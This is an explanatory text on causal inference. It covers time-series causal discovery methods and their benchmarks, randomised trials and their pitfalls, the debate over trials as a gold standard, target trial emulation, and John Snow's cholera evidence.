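Many false links arise because the analysis includes only two series. Runge, Bathiany and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences*, show this with monthly records from the Pacific. Trade winds carry unusually warm air from the east across the central Pacific to the west, where it rises. When the researchers tested two regions at a time, Granger causality linked all three to one another. PCMCI, a method that also holds the past of the third region fixed, came closer to the known circulation.

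Putting every past value of every series into one regression also works poorly. Ten series with 20 lags would give 200 predictors, which makes real effects hard to detect. The PC algorithm avoids this by holding only a few variables fixed at a time, but it is less reliable when series change slowly. X(t−1) is then nearly the same as X(t−2), so once X(t−2) is fixed, X(t−1) adds little to the prediction of Y(t). PC may therefore delete a real link from X(t−1) to Y(t). It may then keep a false link from X(t−2), because it no longer holds X(t−1) fixed when testing that link.

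Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, introduced a version called PCMCI+ to deal with this. It works in three steps:

1. For each series, list the past values of every series up to a chosen maximum lag. Test each one against the present value while holding the strongest other candidates fixed, and delete those that turn out to be independent.
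2. Link every pair of series within the same period. Test these links and the remaining lagged ones, holding fixed the lists from step 1 for both variables, along with various sets of variables from the same period.
3. Point every lagged link forward in time, and orient the links within a period using PC's rules about colliders.

Slow change can even help in step 3. Suppose X and Y are linked within the same period, and X also depends on its own previous value. If that previous value is related to Y but stops being related once we hold the current X fixed, X causes Y. If it is unrelated to Y but becomes related once we hold the current X fixed, X is a collider and Y causes X. In Runge's simulations, PCMCI+ found more of these directions as the series became more persistent, while the rival methods found fewer or found few throughout. Runge corrected the rule for ending step 1 in October 2026,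 but the correction did not affect the simulation results.

PCMCI+ assumes faithfulness, stationary series, no measurement error and no hidden common causes. In the hidden-driver example, it would make the same mistake as Granger's test and draw an arrow from X to Y.

### Methods that allow hidden causes

*High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) introduced LPCMCI, which drops the last of these assumptions. For the hidden driver, LPCMCI would put an arrowhead at Y and a circle, meaning undecided, at X, as FCI did for the needle and the storm.

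LPCMCI can sometimes also detect a hidden common cause of X and Y. Suppose X also depends partly on its own previous value. That earlier value is unrelated to Y, but becomes related to it once we hold the current X fixed. X must then be a collider, so LPCMCI draws a two-headed arrow between X and Y to mark the hidden common cause. In the flooded cellar example, the voltage revealed the unrecorded rain in the same way.

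The results depend on the maximum lag. When some causes are hidden, allowing longer lags can remove links between more recent values even if every test is correct, so researchers should report which lags the analysis covered. Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, found that LPCMCI did much better than random guessing but was far from optimal, and performed worst on lagged links between different series. LPCMCI can also be slow, and *AutoCause* (2026) left it out of a comparison because it exceeded the time limit.

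### Sequences of discrete events

Pump failures and floods happen at irregular times, so a log of them is not a time series with one reading per period. Many methods for such logs use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily changes the rate of later ones:

rate of floods now = base rate + sum of g(time since each earlier pump failure)

The function g describes how much a pump failure raises the rate of floods and how quickly the effect fades. If g is zero at every delay, pump failures don't Granger-cause floods. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes this close match between g and Granger causality as the reason such models dominate the field. The models also share the weaknesses of Granger causality, since an unrecorded storm that stops the pump and later floods the cellar would also give a positive g.

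A full model needs a separate function for every ordered pair of event types. Math (2026), in *SEQ2CAUSE*, studied vehicle fault logs with 29,100 types of event, which would require about 850 million functions. Math instead used a single model trained to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. An earlier event counts as a cause if knowing about it changes the model's prediction of a later event, given everything that came before. Four assumptions support this:

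- Causes come before their effects.
- No common cause is missing from the log.
- Every real effect leaves an association above some minimum strength.
- The model's predictions are close to the true probabilities.

One paper proves that causal errors shrink as predictions improve, and concludes that "every frontier-scale next-token checkpoint is, for free, a causal discovery engine." That conclusion holds only if the method's other assumptions do. Suppose a worn part first triggers a sensor code and later an engine failure, and the log contains no record of the wear. A perfect predictor would use the code to predict the failure, so the method would wrongly name the code as a cause. Better prediction corrects errors in the estimated probabilities, but it can't add the missing wear to the log.

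### Tests on rivers

Most evidence for these methods comes from simulations that satisfy their assumptions. For example, the method in *Causal Ordering for Structure Learning from Time Series* (Sanchez, Machlanski and colleagues, 2025) raised the average F1 score on simulated data from 0.63 to 0.81. F1 combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found. On more realistic medical, air quality and traffic data, the method had the best average score, but older methods scored higher on the individual datasets.

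Rivers allow a test on real data because water flows only one way. In *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected readings taken every 15 minutes for five years at 666 stations in eastern Germany. The correct graph has an arrow from each station to the next one downstream. They scored methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

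Linear Granger causality was the most reliable of the established methods, scoring 0.71 to 0.82 across groups of stations. PCMCI scored 0.62 to 0.83. But guessing that water flows from the smaller river to the larger scored 0.62 to 0.80, which means that much of this performance was possible without causal analysis.

The data also include a direct test of the hidden-driver problem. In one group, the researchers removed the station above a split in the river, leaving stations with an unrecorded common cause. Granger causality scored 0.71 to 0.72 there, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 in the other groups. Rain is another hidden cause in all the groups, and the delays vary because water travels faster when the river is high. *AutoCause* adds that the map of the rivers does not show everything that determines their flow.

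Newer methods score higher than linear Granger causality. *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining* (2026) reports scores of 0.84 to 0.88 on four groups of stations, where linear Granger causality scores 0.75 to 0.81. The model trains first on simulated series, then on real examples. Stein and colleagues had already found that training an earlier model on Bavarian rivers improved its results in eastern Germany. Training on real examples is useful when a field has many similar systems with known answers, but the owner of a single cellar has none to train on.

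### CauFin, a test on company data

Causal discovery is much harder with business records. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark called CauFin, which follows 2,901 American public companies over 31 quarters. It records 71 types of action, such as completing an acquisition or replacing a director, and 11 financial statement items, such as revenue.

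Three annotators judged whether each action affects each item directly, meaning not through any other recorded variable. Of the 651 action-item pairs left after excluding 130 uncertain ones, 222 were direct.

Common actions produce stronger statistics than rare ones, whatever their effects. The researchers therefore calculated AUROC separately for each action. It measures how often a method ranks an item the action directly affects above one it doesn't. The discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700. A simple cross-correlation, which measures how strongly an action correlates with an item in later quarters, scored 0.824.

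| Method | Within each action | Within each item |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| LiNGAM, adapted to repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Average change after an action | 0.646 | 0.571 |
| Linear Granger causality | 0.620 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS (fits a whole nonlinear graph) | 0.575 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD (Granger causality with a neural network) | 0.541 | 0.482 |
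| DYNOTEARS (fits a whole linear graph) | 0.528 | 0.501 |

The 0.824 is less impressive than it looks, because ranking each pair by how many other actions directly affect the same item scores 0.860 without using any financial data. This ranking does well because some items, such as current assets, respond to many actions and others to almost none.

The last column removes this advantage by comparing the effects of different actions on the same item. Cross-correlation still has the highest score, but its lead over Granger causality, 0.643 to 0.579, is within the margin of error. The data therefore give no reason to prefer the complicated methods, but they don't show that cross-correlation is much better at finding causes.

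To see how much the timing mattered, the researchers also moved each company's actions by at least five quarters and ran the methods again. LiNGAM's score fell by only 0.057, from 0.700, while cross-correlation's fell by 0.237. Most of LiNGAM's score therefore came from which companies act and which items respond, rather than from what happened after an action.

#### Why the methods did badly

Many actions were too rare for their effects to be detected reliably. The researchers added artificial effects to the data and found that an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation requires about 752 occurrences of the action. Of the 222 direct pairs, 132 involve actions with fewer occurrences. A simple comparison of companies that did and didn't take an action detected 31% of direct pairs in the rarest quarter and 80% in the most common quarter.

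The effects of companies' actions are also hard to separate, because the typical action occurs in the same quarter as another 89% of the time. Five of the 11 items behave almost like random walks, and a few extreme values account for much of the variation in the others.

One result suggests that a better search algorithm would not be enough. The researchers held fixed the other causes that experts had listed for each item, which in theory should remove the indirect associations and leave the direct ones. But for items such as revenue and income, the score fell from 0.647 to 0.533, and most of the indirect associations remained. The experts' list may be missing some causes, or there may be hidden ones.

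#### How far to trust the labels

The labels are judgments about accounting, not the results of experiments. All three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs, and a financial expert settled most of the disagreements. An annotator may recognise that an action must affect an item even when the effect is too small to matter, and a method that misses that effect will lose points. Still, the labels seem to reflect something real, because the simple comparison of companies that did and didn't take an action scored 0.658 with the true dates and about 0.54 with the shifted dates.

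The scores also overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers chose each method's best settings using the same labels they scored it against. This is less true of PCMCI+, which was too slow to tune fully. It could also hold only two variables fixed at a time, so its score is weak evidence about what the unrestricted version could do.

### Checks before running a method

Most of these problems are visible before anyone runs a discovery method. Several of the following checks come from CauFin:

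- Compare the time between readings with the shortest plausible delay. If the readings are further apart, expect real effects to disappear or look simultaneous.
- List the things that could affect the supposed cause first and the supposed effect later. Add them to the data if possible. If not, use a method that allows hidden causes, and treat an ordinary arrow as provisional.
- Regress each series on its own previous value. If the coefficient is close to 1, analyse changes as well as levels and see whether the results agree.
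- Calculate how much of the variation comes from the most extreme 1% of readings. In CauFin it was between 27% and 76%, even after the researchers had limited the extremes. Repeat the analysis without those readings.
- Add an artificial effect of the smallest size that would matter, and count how often the test finds it. If it usually doesn't, a missing link means little.
- Check how often possible causes occur together. Two that always coincide have to count as one.
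- Move the supposed cause in time by more than its longest plausible delay and run the analysis again. Links that remain equally strong don't depend on the order of events.
- Run a simple cross-correlation as well, and require a more complicated method to do better on cases where the answer is known.

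## Intervening and randomising

The methods so far rely on records of events that nobody controlled. An owner who can switch off the pump can learn more by experimenting, but a single intervention followed by a change is still only one event following another. If the owner switches off the pump and the cellar floods that day, it might have flooded anyway.

A single trial of switching off the pump gives only weak evidence that it affects flooding. Switching it off leads to a flood 58% of the time. If the pump made no difference, the cellar would still flood on 40% of days, its overall rate. A flood after one switch-off is therefore only 1.45 times as likely if the pump has an effect as if it has none.

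Doctors deal with the same problem by using a control group, whose members do not receive the treatment. *The ethics of clinical trials* explains that the control group shows what would have happened without the treatment.

### On-off designs

The simplest comparison uses the same subject several times. The owner could run the pump only on alternate days. Over 20 days, we would expect about six floods with the pump off and two with it on. A change that comes and goes with the intervention is harder to explain as coincidence than a change that happens once.

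The owner would need about 58 days for an 80% chance of detecting the pump's effect, compared with 105 days of ordinary records. Ordinary records are less informative partly because the pump seldom runs when the voltage drops, so they contain few days that show the pump's effect in those conditions.

Comparing a subject with itself also removes the differences between subjects. Senn (2020), in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, contrasts this with comparing separate groups, using data on 71 patients who received both of two treatments, 37 who received only one and 37 who received only the other. If a patient's two readings had a correlation of 0.8, the comparison within the 71 patients would have about a third of the margin of error of the comparison between the two groups of 37.

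On-off designs work only if the effect wears off, so they can't test a surgical operation. Water left over from a day with the pump off may still be in the cellar the next day, so the owner needs to leave a gap between off and on periods. A regular schedule can also coincide with another cause. If a neighbour drains a pond every other day, alternating the pump could make it look responsible for the neighbour's water. Choosing the pump's days at random makes such a coincidence unlikely.

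### Why randomisation works

Randomisation means assigning a treatment by chance, so that nothing about the subjects influences who receives it. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether an experimenter forces the barometer's needle down (B = 1) or up (B = 0). As before, C(1) and C(0) are the day's potential outcomes with the needle down and up. Then:

E[C | B = 1] = E[C(1) | B = 1] = E[C(1)]

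E[C | B = 0] = E[C(0) | B = 0] = E[C(0)]

The first step in each line holds because C(1) is what we observe when the needle is down, and C(0) is what we observe when it is up. The second step holds because the coin has no connection with the weather, so the potential outcomes are independent of the toss. Subtracting one line from the other gives:

E[C | B = 1] − E[C | B = 0] = E[C(1) − C(0)] = P(C | do(B)) − P(C | do(not B))

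The difference between the groups therefore estimates the average effect of the intervention. Without randomisation the second step can fail, and the observed difference has two parts:

observed difference = E[C(1) − C(0) | B = 1] + (E[C(0) | B = 1] − E[C(0) | B = 0])

The first part is the average effect on the treated days. The part in brackets is selection bias, the difference there would have been between the groups without treatment. When the needle moves by itself, it has no effect and the selection bias is 58% − 22% = 36 points, so the whole association is bias.

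If the coin sets the needle each day for 1,000 days, the needle is down on about 500 of them and up on the rest. The pressure drops on about 250 days in each group. Each group then has about 175 storms on the days when the pressure drops and 25 on the other days, for a total of 200, or 40%, so the difference between the groups disappears. In the same experiment with the pump, the 36-point difference in flooding would remain, because the pump does affect flooding.

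The experimenter does not need records of the pressure, or even to know that pressure matters. But the conditional independence tests could rule out the needle as a cause only when the records included the pressure.

Real tosses won't divide the days exactly evenly. If the needle had no effect on storms, the two storm rates would differ by less than about six percentage points in 95% of 1,000-day experiments.

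### Fisher's exact test

The statistician Ronald Fisher showed how to use random assignment to judge whether a result could be due to chance. Suppose a doctor has eight patients and draws lots to choose four for a new drug. There are 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 equally likely choices.

Suppose the four treated patients are the four who recover fastest. If the drug had no effect on anyone, those four would have recovered fastest whichever patients received it. Only one of the 70 choices picks out those four, so the probability of this result if the drug has no effect is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Fisher's example, from 1935, was a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. With eight cups, four of each kind, someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

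The same count works for less perfect results. Suppose the owner draws lots to choose four of eight days on which to switch the pump off, and the cellar floods on four of those eight days.

| Floods with the pump off | Possible assignments | Chance under no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

If three of the four floods happened with the pump off, the chance of a result at least that strong would be 17 in 70, or 24%, so the result would be little evidence of an effect.

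The test assumes only that chance made the assignment in the way described, so it doesn't need a bell curve or a large sample. Another reason to avoid strict alternation is that it leaves just two possible schedules when a coin toss decides only whether the first day is on or off. Even a perfect result would then have a probability of one half if there were no effect.

The figure of 1 in 70 is the probability of the result if the treatment does nothing. The probability that the treatment does nothing is a different quantity, because it depends partly on how plausible an effect was beforehand. A small experiment can also easily miss a real effect. In the cellar, the only result from eight days that would fall below the usual 5% threshold is floods on all four days with the pump off and none on the other four, and that would occur only 4% of the time.

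### What can go wrong in a trial

The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy after the menopause, shows several problems that arise in trials. It randomly assigned 8,506 women to a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 to a placebo. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported its final results on heart disease.

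Chance can produce uneven groups, especially in small trials. If the pressure drops on four days of an eight-day barometer experiment, those days split 3 to 1 or worse between the groups in 34 of the 70 possible assignments. The women's groups were nearly identical, but 1.1% of the hormone group and 1.5% of the placebo group had previously had surgery or a similar procedure to open or bypass blocked heart arteries. The researchers adjusted for this difference. According to The Psychologist, testing whether such differences are statistically significant is usually pointless, since chance created the groups. One exception is a variable that the randomisation method should have balanced, because a large difference may reveal a mistake. Researchers can balance age, for example, by randomising separately within each age group.

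People don't always take the treatment they are assigned. In this trial 42% of the hormone group and 38% of the placebo group stopped taking their pills, and by the sixth year doctors had prescribed hormones to 10.7% of the placebo group. Statisticians usually still compare the groups as assigned, which they call an intention-to-treat analysis. This preserves the benefit of randomisation but measures the effect of assignment, which is usually weaker than the effect of the treatment. If a helper forgot to switch off the pump on a random 40% of the assigned days, the difference in flooding would fall from 36 points to about 22.

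Comparing people by what they actually took can bring confounding back, because those who take pills reliably may be healthier in other ways. The trial's hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.24 when women were compared by assigned treatment. It rose to 1.50 when the researchers stopped counting each woman six months after she departed from that treatment. The higher figure might be closer to the effect of taking the hormones, but it might also reflect differences between the women who kept to their treatment and those who didn't, and Manson and colleagues advise caution about it.

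Dropout distorts a trial's results most when it depends on both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a useless drug has unpleasant side effects. Each group has 200 patients, of whom 80 recover, but half of the 120 treated patients who don't recover leave the trial. Among those who remain, 80 of 140 treated patients have recovered (57%), compared with 40% of the control group. Unequal dropout rates are a warning sign. Researchers can also recalculate the results under extreme assumptions about the missing patients. Here the treated group's recovery rate would be 40% if none of the 60 missing patients recovered and 70% if all of them did, so the trial can't rule out that the drug is useless.

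In the hormone trial, 541 women (3.3%) were lost to follow-up or stopped reporting their health, more than the 335 who developed heart disease. The missing women could have changed the result only if their outcomes differed greatly between the groups.

A treatment can also affect people who don't receive it. A vaccine protects unvaccinated neighbours, so comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people understates its benefit. A trial of job training can instead overstate the benefit if graduates take jobs that people in the control group would otherwise have had. One sign of this spillover is that the control group's results change as more people around its members receive the treatment. Researchers can reduce it by randomising whole towns, if the towns have little contact with each other.

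Blinding means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. It fails when the treatment is obvious, as a strong dose of a psychedelic usually is. Patients who know they received the real drug may expect to feel better and report that they do. Researchers can check by asking patients to guess their group. If the groups are equal in size and well over half of patients guess correctly, that suggests the blinding failed, though patients may also have guessed from a real improvement. Failed blinding is a bigger problem when a trial measures reported mood than when it counts deaths. In the hormone trial, the doctors who confirmed heart attacks did not know which treatment the women had received.

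Finally, a correct result may not apply elsewhere. Suppose the cellar floods only on wet days, which are 60% of days, and switching off the pump raises the chance of a flood on those days by 60 percentage points. Averaged over all days, the effect is the 36 points the owner measured. In a drier town where 20% of days are wet, the same pump would have an average effect of only 12 points. The hormone trial tested one combination of drugs at one dose, in women with an average age of 63. Its results don't automatically apply to other drugs or to women in their early fifties.

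### The dispute over the gold standard

According to *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, about 140 trials are published worldwide each day. Many researchers call such trials the gold standard of evidence, but some philosophers and economists think this overrates randomisation.

#### Worrall's objection

The philosopher John Worrall argues that randomisation cannot deliver the balance its supporters promise. He reasons that even if any one factor is likely to be balanced, there are "indefinitely many possible confounding factors", so the chance that at least one is unbalanced may be high (2002 paper, quoted in Senn, 2015, *Randomization, ratios and rationality*).

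The arithmetic supports Worrall. If a trial has 100 independent background factors, and each has a 5% chance of a noticeable imbalance, the chance of at least one imbalance is over 99%. The objection is also about the trial actually carried out, where the groups can be unbalanced even if they would balance on average over endless repetitions.

Senn replies that a trial is not concerned with indefinitely many variables. What matters is their combined effect on the outcome, and factors that favour one group partly offset factors that favour the other. With n patients in each group and outcomes that have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of:

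σ × √(2/n)

Chance imbalances between randomised groups add the same uncertainty whether the variation in outcomes comes from one factor or ten thousand, because the more factors share a given amount of variation, the less each one matters. The confidence interval already allows for these imbalances, including those in factors nobody has thought of. If a trial were perfectly balanced, the usual interval would be too wide.

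If a researcher can see that the treated patients are older, the analysis should adjust for age even though treatment was randomly assigned, preferably under a plan made in advance. Randomisation then guards against bias from unobserved factors.

Worrall also argues that researchers don't need to randomise to stop doctors from steering healthier patients towards a treatment. A colleague who knows nothing about the patients could assign them by an arbitrary rule. This may work almost as well, but researchers have to show that the rule is unrelated to the patients' prospects. If the rule is strict alternation, a doctor who works it out can delay enrolling a sick patient until the next place is in the group the doctor prefers. A concealed random list makes this much harder.

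These replies give good reasons to randomise, but they do not show that trials are always necessary or sufficient. Senn (2013) agrees with much of Worrall's criticism and accepts that trials cannot meet every need for evidence.

#### Deaton and Cartwright's objections

Unlike Worrall, the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue, according to Maziarz, that the average influence of the confounders has to balance, not each confounder separately. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* summarises their own objections, which concern the value of a trial's result.

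An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate from a randomised trial with 50 people in each group will typically be off by about 0.2. The estimate from an observational study with 10,000 people in each group and a bias of 0.05 will typically be off by only about 0.05, so it will usually be closer to the true effect.

The trial's confidence interval shows how large its chance error is likely to be. The observational study's margin of error, 0.03, ignores its bias, and the data might look the same if that bias were 0.5. Preferring the larger, observational study therefore requires outside evidence that its bias is small.

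Another objection is that an average effect may be of little use to an individual. If a drug improves 60% of patients by one point and makes the other 40% worse by one point, its average effect is a gain of 0.2 points, but prescribing it to everyone would harm that 40%. Observational studies that estimate averages have the same limitation. Researchers can use trials to look for effects in particular groups, though this takes many more patients. For a stable, long-lasting condition, an on-off trial can estimate the effect in a single patient.

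Deaton and Cartwright's criticism of extrapolating from trials is harder to answer. Randomisation justifies a conclusion about the people in the trial. To apply the result to other people, researchers need to know what the effect depends on, such as the number of wet days, and how those conditions differ elsewhere. A trial in one place may not show either, but that doesn't make an observational study in the same place any better.

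### How observational studies compare with trials

Observational studies produce far more claims than trials could check. In *Results of Observational Studies*, Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014) found 2,007 associations reported in the abstracts of one long-running project, the American Nurses' Health Study, and 58% of them were statistically significant. Trials that have addressed the same questions show how far such results can be trusted.

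#### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Before the Women's Health Initiative, doctors had reason to think that hormone therapy protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis of observational studies in which women taking oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the heart disease risk of other women.

The trial instead found more heart disease among women taking hormones. Its first report, *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), gave a hazard ratio of 1.29 for heart disease. The safety board had stopped the trial early because breast cancer had increased and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The final analysis gave a ratio of 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54), with 39 cases of heart disease per 10,000 women a year with hormones and 33 without. This is strong evidence against a reduction of a third,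 though only weak evidence of a small increase.

Confounding is an obvious explanation, since women who chose hormones may have been wealthier and healthier. Timing also mattered, as the hazard ratio in the trial was 1.81 in the first year and 0.70 from the sixth year on. A study that compares current users with non-users can miss early harm, because women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones may have stopped or died before the study began. The waiting-list example of immortal time involved a similar bias.

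In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008), Hernán, Alonso and colleagues therefore reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a series of trials. They compared women who had just started hormone therapy with similar women who had not, and followed both groups from that point. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 overall, though both confidence intervals included 1. They concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the remaining gap between the two studies.

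The effect of time since menopause is still uncertain. The trial's hazard ratio was 0.89 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it, but this difference could have arisen by chance. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) describes how such results led to the "timing hypothesis" that starting earlier carries a different risk.

Observational studies of menopausal hormone therapy were right about some outcomes. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covered 26 trials and 47 observational studies. Hormone users had more blood clots in the veins in both, with a risk ratio of 1.70 in the trials and 1.32 in the observational studies.

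#### LaLonde's job-training comparison

In the 1970s an American programme called the National Supported Work demonstration offered training to people with very poor job prospects and assigned places at random. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde asked whether researchers could have measured its effect without the control group. He kept the trainees, replaced the control group with people from national surveys, and applied the statistical adjustments economists commonly used.

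*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the results. In the trial, training raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. The estimates based on surveys varied widely, and many were large and negative. The men in the two main surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, while the trainees had earned about $3,000, so the adjustments had to make up for a large difference in earlier earnings.

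In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used only men whose 1974 earnings were on record and compared trainees with survey members who had similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that a person receives the treatment, given their recorded characteristics. Their estimates came close to the trial's result of $1,794 for these men.

Imbens and Xu tested a range of newer methods on the same data. With one survey, an unadjusted comparison made training appear to reduce earnings by $8,497. Every adjustment method gave a positive estimate. When the researchers also removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates clustered around the trial's figure for the remaining men, $1,911. With the other survey, the same procedure gave negative estimates, whereas the trial found a gain of $306, although the uncertainty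 was large. Most estimates for LaLonde's original group of men were also negative.

A placebo test suggests that the success with the first survey was partly luck. The researchers estimated the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began, so the true effect must be zero. The trial data gave an estimate close to zero, but the survey comparisons gave large negative estimates with every method. The newer methods could reliably compare people with similar records, but those people still differed in ways the records did not capture.

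A study of lottery players in Massachusetts passed a similar test. Its data included six years of earnings before the prize, which probably captured most of the relevant differences between winners of large and small prizes. Long records from before the treatment therefore help researchers adjust for such differences more accurately and detect when the adjustment has failed.

#### Trials reconstructed from insurance claims

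A project called RCT-DUPLICATE tried to reproduce 32 drug trials with American insurance records. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), describe the method, known as target trial emulation:

1. Choose a trial whose patients, treatments and outcomes the records can identify.
2. Apply the trial's entry rules to the records, and follow patients from the day they start one of the drugs.
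3. Match patients on propensity scores, using more than 100 characteristics from before treatment.
4. Register the plan publicly before comparing outcomes, then compare the result with the trial's.

The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. In 66% of cases the estimate from the records fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. Four of the comparisons show how much the quality of the match varied:

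| Trial | Condition | Trial's hazard ratio | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

For the LEADER trial, adjustment removed most of a large bias. For IMPACT, the insurance records suggested harm where the trial found a benefit. This difference may come from the trial's design rather than from confounding. Patients had to stop their usual medication when they joined, which may have made some of them worse, and insurance records of ordinary care could not reproduce that effect.

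The researchers therefore separated the 16 trials they could imitate closely from the 16 they could not. The correlation was 0.93 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. They divided the trials this way after seeing where the difficulties were, so the result is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons. Removing one or two unusual trials could also shift the overall correlation to anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86.

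The results for CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE are more convincing because the researchers registered their plans and finished their analyses before the trials reported. For PRONOUNCE, a trial of prostate cancer treatments, the estimate was 1.35 from the records and 1.28 from the trial. The researchers also checked 35 outcomes on which the drugs' effects were already known, much as in a placebo test, and found the expected result for 83%.

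#### The 2026 review

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. Agreement was weaker across this wider range of data and treatments.

| | All pairs | Closely imitated trials |
|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 2026 review, correlation | 0.58 | 0.83 |

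On average, an emulation's estimate was 0.97 times the trial's, so there was no clear overall bias. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, and only 59% of the estimates were within 20% of the trial's. Agreement tended to be worse when a drug took time to work or when the patients in the records differed from those in the trial. In two studies that matched the trial poorly, 98.8% of the patients in the records were men, compared with 66% in the trial.

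The review also gives an example of how much the design matters. A Swedish study that copied the design of a trial called IDEAL found hazard ratios of 0.96 to 0.97 for death, consistent with the trial's results. Conventional analyses reversed the association because they introduced biases related to time and survival.

Researchers usually knew the trial's result before they began their emulation, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so unsuccessful attempts may be missing from the literature. In an earlier analysis by Hemkens and others of 16 comparisons where the observational study came before the trial, the observational studies exaggerated the effects on mortality by an average ratio of 1.31. Those studies were not designed as emulations, so the figure doesn't show how emulations would perform when the trial's result is unknown. But it is a reason to give extra weight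 to predictions such as those for CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE.

Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that even the word "emulation" is too strong, because records cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. This limitation matters most for the uses that make the method attractive. The Harvard Gazette's *Real world answers for patients running out of time* (2026) gives the example of using records to find out whether a treatment tested on middle-aged men works equally well for pregnant women. Researchers can check that their method reproduces the trial's result in men, but they still have to assume that it accounts equally well for whatever leads doctors to prescribe the treatment to some pregnant women and not others.

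## When no experiment can be run

Researchers can use a natural experiment instead of adjusting for recorded differences between people. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes the supposed cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome, much as a coin toss would. The English physician John Snow used one in the 1850s to show that contaminated water spread cholera, although he is better known for the removal of a pump handle, which is weaker evidence.

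### The Broad Street pump

At the end of August 1854, cholera broke out around Broad Street in London. John Snow's *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) reports more than 500 fatal attacks in ten days within 250 yards of one street corner. Snow suspected the water from the Broad Street pump and persuaded the parish to remove its handle on 8 September. The outbreak soon ended, but Snow's own table of fatal attacks and deaths makes it unlikely that removing the handle ended it, although people often tell the story that way.

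| Date in 1854 | New fatal attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 56 | 3 |
| 1 September | 143 | 70 |
| 2 September | 116 | 127 |
| 4 September | 46 | 71 |
| 6 September | 20 | 37 |
| 8 September (handle removed) | 12 | 30 |
| 10 September | 5 | 18 |
| 12 September | 1 | 6 |

New cholera attacks had already fallen by 92% from their peak by the day the pump handle came off. In cases like this, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and compares the projection with what happened afterwards. From 1 to 8 September, attacks fell by an average of 30% a day. If they had kept falling at that rate, there would have been about 23 in the next five days, compared with the 25 that occurred.

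The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Neither assumption is certain here, because many residents had fled. Snow acknowledged that attacks had fallen too far by then to show whether the water was still dangerous.

The water could still have caused the outbreak, even if removing the handle came too late to affect it much. Snow had better evidence in the case of a woman in Hampstead, several miles away, who had water from the pump brought to her house because she liked the taste. She died of cholera, although she had not been near Broad Street.

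### Snow's comparison of water companies

Two water companies, Lambeth and Southwark & Vauxhall, had once competed for customers in the same parts of south London, so neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. More than 300,000 people lived in these mixed districts, according to Michigan State University's online archive on Snow. Before cholera returned in 1853, Lambeth moved its intake up the Thames, beyond the reach of the tide and London's sewage. Southwark & Vauxhall was not due to move until 1855.

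Snow visited houses where people had died and asked which company supplied them. If nobody knew, Snow tested the water for salt, since Southwark & Vauxhall's was much saltier. The University of East Anglia's *Snow's "Grand Experiment"* gives the results:

| Supplier | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark & Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |

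If Lambeth's customers had died at the other company's rate, there would have been about 823 deaths among them instead of 98.

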